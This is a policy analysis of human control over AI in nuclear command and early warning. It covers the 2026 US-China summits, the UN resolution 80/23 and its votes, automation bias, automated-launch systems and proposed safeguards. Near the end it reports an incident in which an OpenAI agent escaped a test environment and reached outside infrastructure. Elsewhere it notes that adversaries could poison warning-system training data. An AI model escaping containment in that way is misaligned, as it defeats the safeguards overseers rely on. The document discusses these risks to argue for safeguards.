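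Unlike either formula, an incident channel could help officers recognize a false alarm. If one country's warning software misread a missile test as an attack, a quick message from the other country might give officers the independent evidence that Petrov had to wait for. But the two sides would have only minutes to send the message and decide whether to believe it. The governments have not said whether the channel would cover such a case. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The military memorandum may be more useful for a missile warning, since it would connect the people who handle such warnings. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported analysts' view that the steps mattered because the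 new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

Xi spoke about human control at the White House, but in general terms. Li and Yan (2026), in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, report his call to "保持人类对人工智能技术的管控", or keep human control over AI technology. This is much broader than the presidents' agreement in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, since it also covers civilian AI, but it does not reserve any decision for a person. A government could say that it controlled its warning software because its engineers could switch the software off, even if no officer checked individual warnings. Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

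### Shenzhen, November 2026

The new dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again eight days later in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent then gave the most specific account so far of an understanding between them on military AI.

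Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, includes these remarks but does not quote him on nuclear weapons.

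Bessent's three versions differ in scope. The first covers any military decision, which would include classifying a missile warning. The other two cover only major actions or the launch of major operations. All three would require a human to take part in launching a nuclear strike, but taking part is a weaker requirement than control. An officer who presses a button to confirm a plan that AI has chosen is taking part, even without the time or authority to reject it. If the two later versions describe the agreement accurately, it covers major conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but it demands less of the human than the Lima statement did.

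The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's account. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xinhua's report on the meeting, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI security risks and "确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下". Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026) for Guangming Online, translates this as a call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, military decisions or the Lima statement, and both attribute the words on human control to Xi alone. The joint agreement they report is an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

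The White House does not seem to have published its own readout that would settle the point. Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both saw value in minimal safeguards for AI but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Yet a rule that humans must take part in every major military operation would define at least one safeguard fairly clearly. Bessent may have been describing a separate part of the conversation, or he may have made a general exchange sound firmer than it was.

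China's silence is weak evidence against Bessent's account. Chinese statements in May had not affirmed the American claim of an agreement on Iran, but Xinhua reported in its September list that both presidents wanted Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. China can therefore leave a point out of one account and endorse something close to it later. It does not appear to have later endorsed Bessent's account in this way. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

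Neither government appears to have reaffirmed the Lima statement at any of the three meetings in 2026. This makes little difference to American policy, because the Trump administration has separately repeated the broad formula. It matters more for China, which did not endorse that formula in Seoul and whose statements at the 2026 summits were about AI in general. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

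## The 2025 UN resolution and the dispute over putting human control into practice

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address those risks. States without nuclear weapons wrote the text, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

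Mexico led the drafting of the resolution. Mexico (2025) told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that the world faced the once unimaginable possibility of AI making decisions on using nuclear weapons. Consultations began in July, and in October Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The UN General Assembly record lists ten later sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland.

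Three of these sponsors, Austria, Ireland and Malta, had also endorsed the American declaration after it lost its nuclear clause. Their sponsorship suggests that states opposed to nuclear weapons object more to wording that seems to accept the weapons than to human control. The resolution avoids seeming to accept them by repeating "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of its three substantive paragraphs. The preamble adds that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament.

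### What the Assembly asked for

In the first paragraph of the non-binding resolution, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.

The resolution covers whole systems, from the sensors to the radio links, so its scope is wider than that of the broad formula, which covers only "critical" actions. But "oversight" is weaker than the "involvement" that the three Western powers promised. For example, a supervisor who reviews a warning system's performance once a month oversees it without taking part in any single assessment.

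In the second paragraph, which is more practical, the UN General Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and affirming that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". To operationalize human control, a policy has to identify the steps at which a person acts and what that person may do. States may withhold information where national security requires it, and reporting to international forums is voluntary. "Nuclear-weapon states" is also the NPT's term for the five recognised powers, so Israel, for example, could say that the request does not apply to it.

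The preamble cites both the narrow formula from Lima and the French and British version of the broad formula, without noting how they differ. It also lists the sponsors' fears: less time to respond, distorted information, and false or misleading output from AI systems that malfunction or that an intruder has tampered with. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought this passage confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI.

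### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates this vote to 6 November, but governments were already explaining their votes on 31 October. The Assembly then adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

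| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | The initiative is premature, key terms have no agreed meaning, and nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None given in the debates of 30 October and 3 November, where both spoke on other nuclear drafts |
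| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | Concepts need more discussion, and AI could improve nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside NC3 and differences between states' practices, according to RSIS |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the resolution even though it closely resembled their own promise. The only reason they gave in their joint statement was that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This objection has some merit, since the preamble welcomes AI mainly as an aid to disarmament, for example in verification, and does not mention better early warning.

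Other governments made much the same complaint without voting against the resolution. Australia wanted more on AI's opportunities but voted in favour (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The three powers therefore probably had a further reason for voting against it.

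The United States may have opposed the resolution because it is hostile to international rules on AI. It also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes its warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". But France and Britain neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained on it, so hostility to AI rules cannot explain their votes on the nuclear resolution.

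The wording of the nuclear resolution better explains all three governments' positions. Their own formula lets each government decide which actions are critical, while the Assembly's demand had no such limit and came with a request to publish policies and report on them. RSIS similarly suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. None of the three governments gave this reason publicly, so it is an inference.

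Mexico had softened the draft during the consultations. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back".

Russia's objections went further. Its delegate said that separating nuclear AI from the wider subject of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. He also argued that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be "speculative" and open to varied interpretations. The last point is fair, and Switzerland and India raised similar doubts, but the resolution's third paragraph calls on states to develop such common understandings. Russia did not offer a commitment of its own when it explained its vote.

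The only source for China's view of the resolution is a second-hand summary by RSIS. However, when China opposed a Japanese resolution at the same session, it said that transparency should be voluntary and should reflect differences in states' arsenals, policies and security. A request to publish rules for nuclear command would be hard to reconcile with that position, whereas the sentence China accepted in Lima did not require it to publish anything.

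India abstained, but its delegate said something new, that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", which is close to the narrow formula. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because political control has primacy there. The statement therefore probably describes existing policy.

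### From the vote to September 2026

The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's autumn 2026 session, which gave sponsors a chance to propose another text but did not commit anyone to doing so. It created no new body but directed states to existing forums, including meetings of treaty parties. The 2026 NPT review conference was an obvious place to start, since all five nuclear-weapon states belong to that treaty.

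After that conference, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, September 2026) that there were still no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for keeping a human in the loop. He added that the nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice.

### A human who only approves

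Even if a government fully accepted the resolution, its officers might still do little except approve a machine's recommendations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has shortened a crisis so much that they need AI to keep up.

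The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a minimum standard under which decision-makers must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Challenging an assessment is much harder than labelling it as AI-generated, because an officer who doubts it needs other evidence to set against it, and collecting that evidence takes time.

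Kimball expects automation bias to be worst under stress, and points out that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. RSIS adds that a model's advice can look more objective than a colleague's. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source provides measurements. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published data on how often officers in its warning centres reject a machine's advice, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

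An officer who has come to trust a warning system may let more false alarms reach the president, even with the same formal powers. The hypothetical system in the discussion of Lima would raise about 0.3 false alarms a year. If the officer on duty rejects nine in ten of them, one reaches the president about every 33 years. If the officer trusts the system and rejects only half, one reaches the president about every seven years.

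More accurate software could even let more false warnings reach the president. If engineers cut false alarms from 0.3 to 0.1 a year, but officers relax and reject only half of them instead of nine in ten, a false warning reaches the president about once in 20 years instead of once in 33. With a tenfold cut in false alarms and the same loss of vigilance, one would reach the president about every 67 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government would have to measure how the officer and the software perform together before it could say that AI had made its warning system safer.

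Even the software alone is hard to evaluate. RSIS notes that developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, and that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. No records exist of real nuclear missile attacks for a system to learn from. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored a particular threat, and the operators might not find out until a crisis.

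### Possible benefits and present use

The Observer Research Foundation argues that AI could still be useful in nuclear command, since more accurate processing could improve early warning, reduce false alarms and potentially prevent accidental launches. It reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in which Chinese, American and Russian sources all show interest in AI for early warning and decision support. Russian sources also mention using it to plan retaliation. Some Chinese experts have warned against trusting such systems too much.

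Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. They judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued there on uses such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, but the focus was on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. They saw modest progress in diplomacy and called the Lima statement a valuable first step, but said much work remained.

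The head of US Strategic Command gave a different impression in March 2026, saying that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Both accounts can be true if most of this AI analyses data and does not warn of attacks or carry orders. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that intelligence analysis software outside nuclear command can still shape what a president believes about an adversary's intentions. This lends support to Pakistan's complaint that a resolution limited to NC3 misses part of the danger.

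### Why a government might want to automate

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why a government might see an advantage in handing a launch decision to a machine. The declarations are based on the assumption that this would be in nobody's interest. Schwartz and Horowitz regard automated launch as incredibly dangerous, and Horowitz had promoted the American commitment to human control when he worked at the Pentagon.

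Their argument starts from the weakness of nuclear threats. If two states can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the target has good reason to think it is a bluff. The long-standing norm against nuclear use adds to the doubt. Automation could remove some of that doubt, because the target could no longer count on a leader to step back at the last moment.

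Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment with members of the British Parliament and the British public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

Because the survey included legislators, it is better evidence than a poll of the public alone, but answering a survey is still very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. The scenario also skips the difficult step of convincing the adversary that the machine exists and that nobody will switch it off, which a real government would have to do while keeping the workings secret enough to prevent sabotage. If the adversary were not convinced, the automation would add danger without adding leverage.

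The best-known precedent is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Its purpose was defensive, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the Soviet leaders. It monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system.

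Under the narrow formula, the Soviet Union could have claimed that Dead Hand complied, because a person would still have made the decision to launch. But a machine would have determined when that person received the authority, and the person would have had no contact with anyone able to correct a mistake. The broad formula fits the case better, since the transfer of authority is surely critical to executing a decision.

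If Schwartz and Horowitz are right, a government that keeps a promise of human control gives up a way to make its threats more believable. The promise is therefore more meaningful than it seemed when no government appeared to want automated launch. But a government also has a motive to break it in a crisis, when more believable threats would be most useful.

### Safeguards and secret software

Most of the proposed remedies start with domestic action by each nuclear-armed state. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nine to hold regular fail-safe reviews, like the one Congress ordered in the United States, and to consider AI in them. It warns that older reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

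The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to check whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. It also wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. A review could also test for automation bias by inserting false warnings into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Officers who know they are in an exercise may be more sceptical than they would be in a crisis, so the test would probably understate the bias.

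Kimball also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network supports layered barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their assigned role. It cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident is a good reason not to rely on a developer's assurances about how a model will behave, although, as the network acknowledges, it does not show that an AI system could break into nuclear command.

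Some participants in the debate want a treaty. In July 2026, a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and others adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Negotiators would have to decide which uses count as "reckless", just as they would with "critical" in the broad formula.

Any such treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but software has no visible size or location, and a government could change it an hour after an inspection. Foreign experts allowed to examine the code might learn how to blind a warning system or block a launch order. A demonstration on a separate computer would avoid that risk, but it would not prove the same program was running in the command centre. According to the Observer Research Foundation, non-nuclear states argue that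 this difficulty deepens mistrust, since each nuclear power may assume its rivals have automated more than they admit.

Published policies would help a little. Other governments could not confirm that a state followed its own rules, but they could question gaps and notice changes. Officials inside the country could also cite the policies when objecting to a new system. Fail-safe reviews would do more to protect a state from its own errors than to reassure its rivals, because the results would mostly stay secret.

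Other measures do not deal with the software itself. The European Leadership Network recommends notifying other states of exercises that involve autonomous systems, modelled on the Vienna Document, under which European and other states tell one another about major military activities. A rival can see whether a notice arrived and whether the exercise matched it. The Network also recommends regular tests of hotlines, procedures for AI incidents, and a common agenda for the five nuclear-weapon states that includes how AI assessments are treated in warning systems.

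The network also favours de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer to prepare. Some forms, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, would be easier to inspect than a computer program. De-alerting would give people time to question a warning, whatever software had produced it. But a state that fears a surprise attack may see the extra time as a weakness, and the same fear makes automation attractive.
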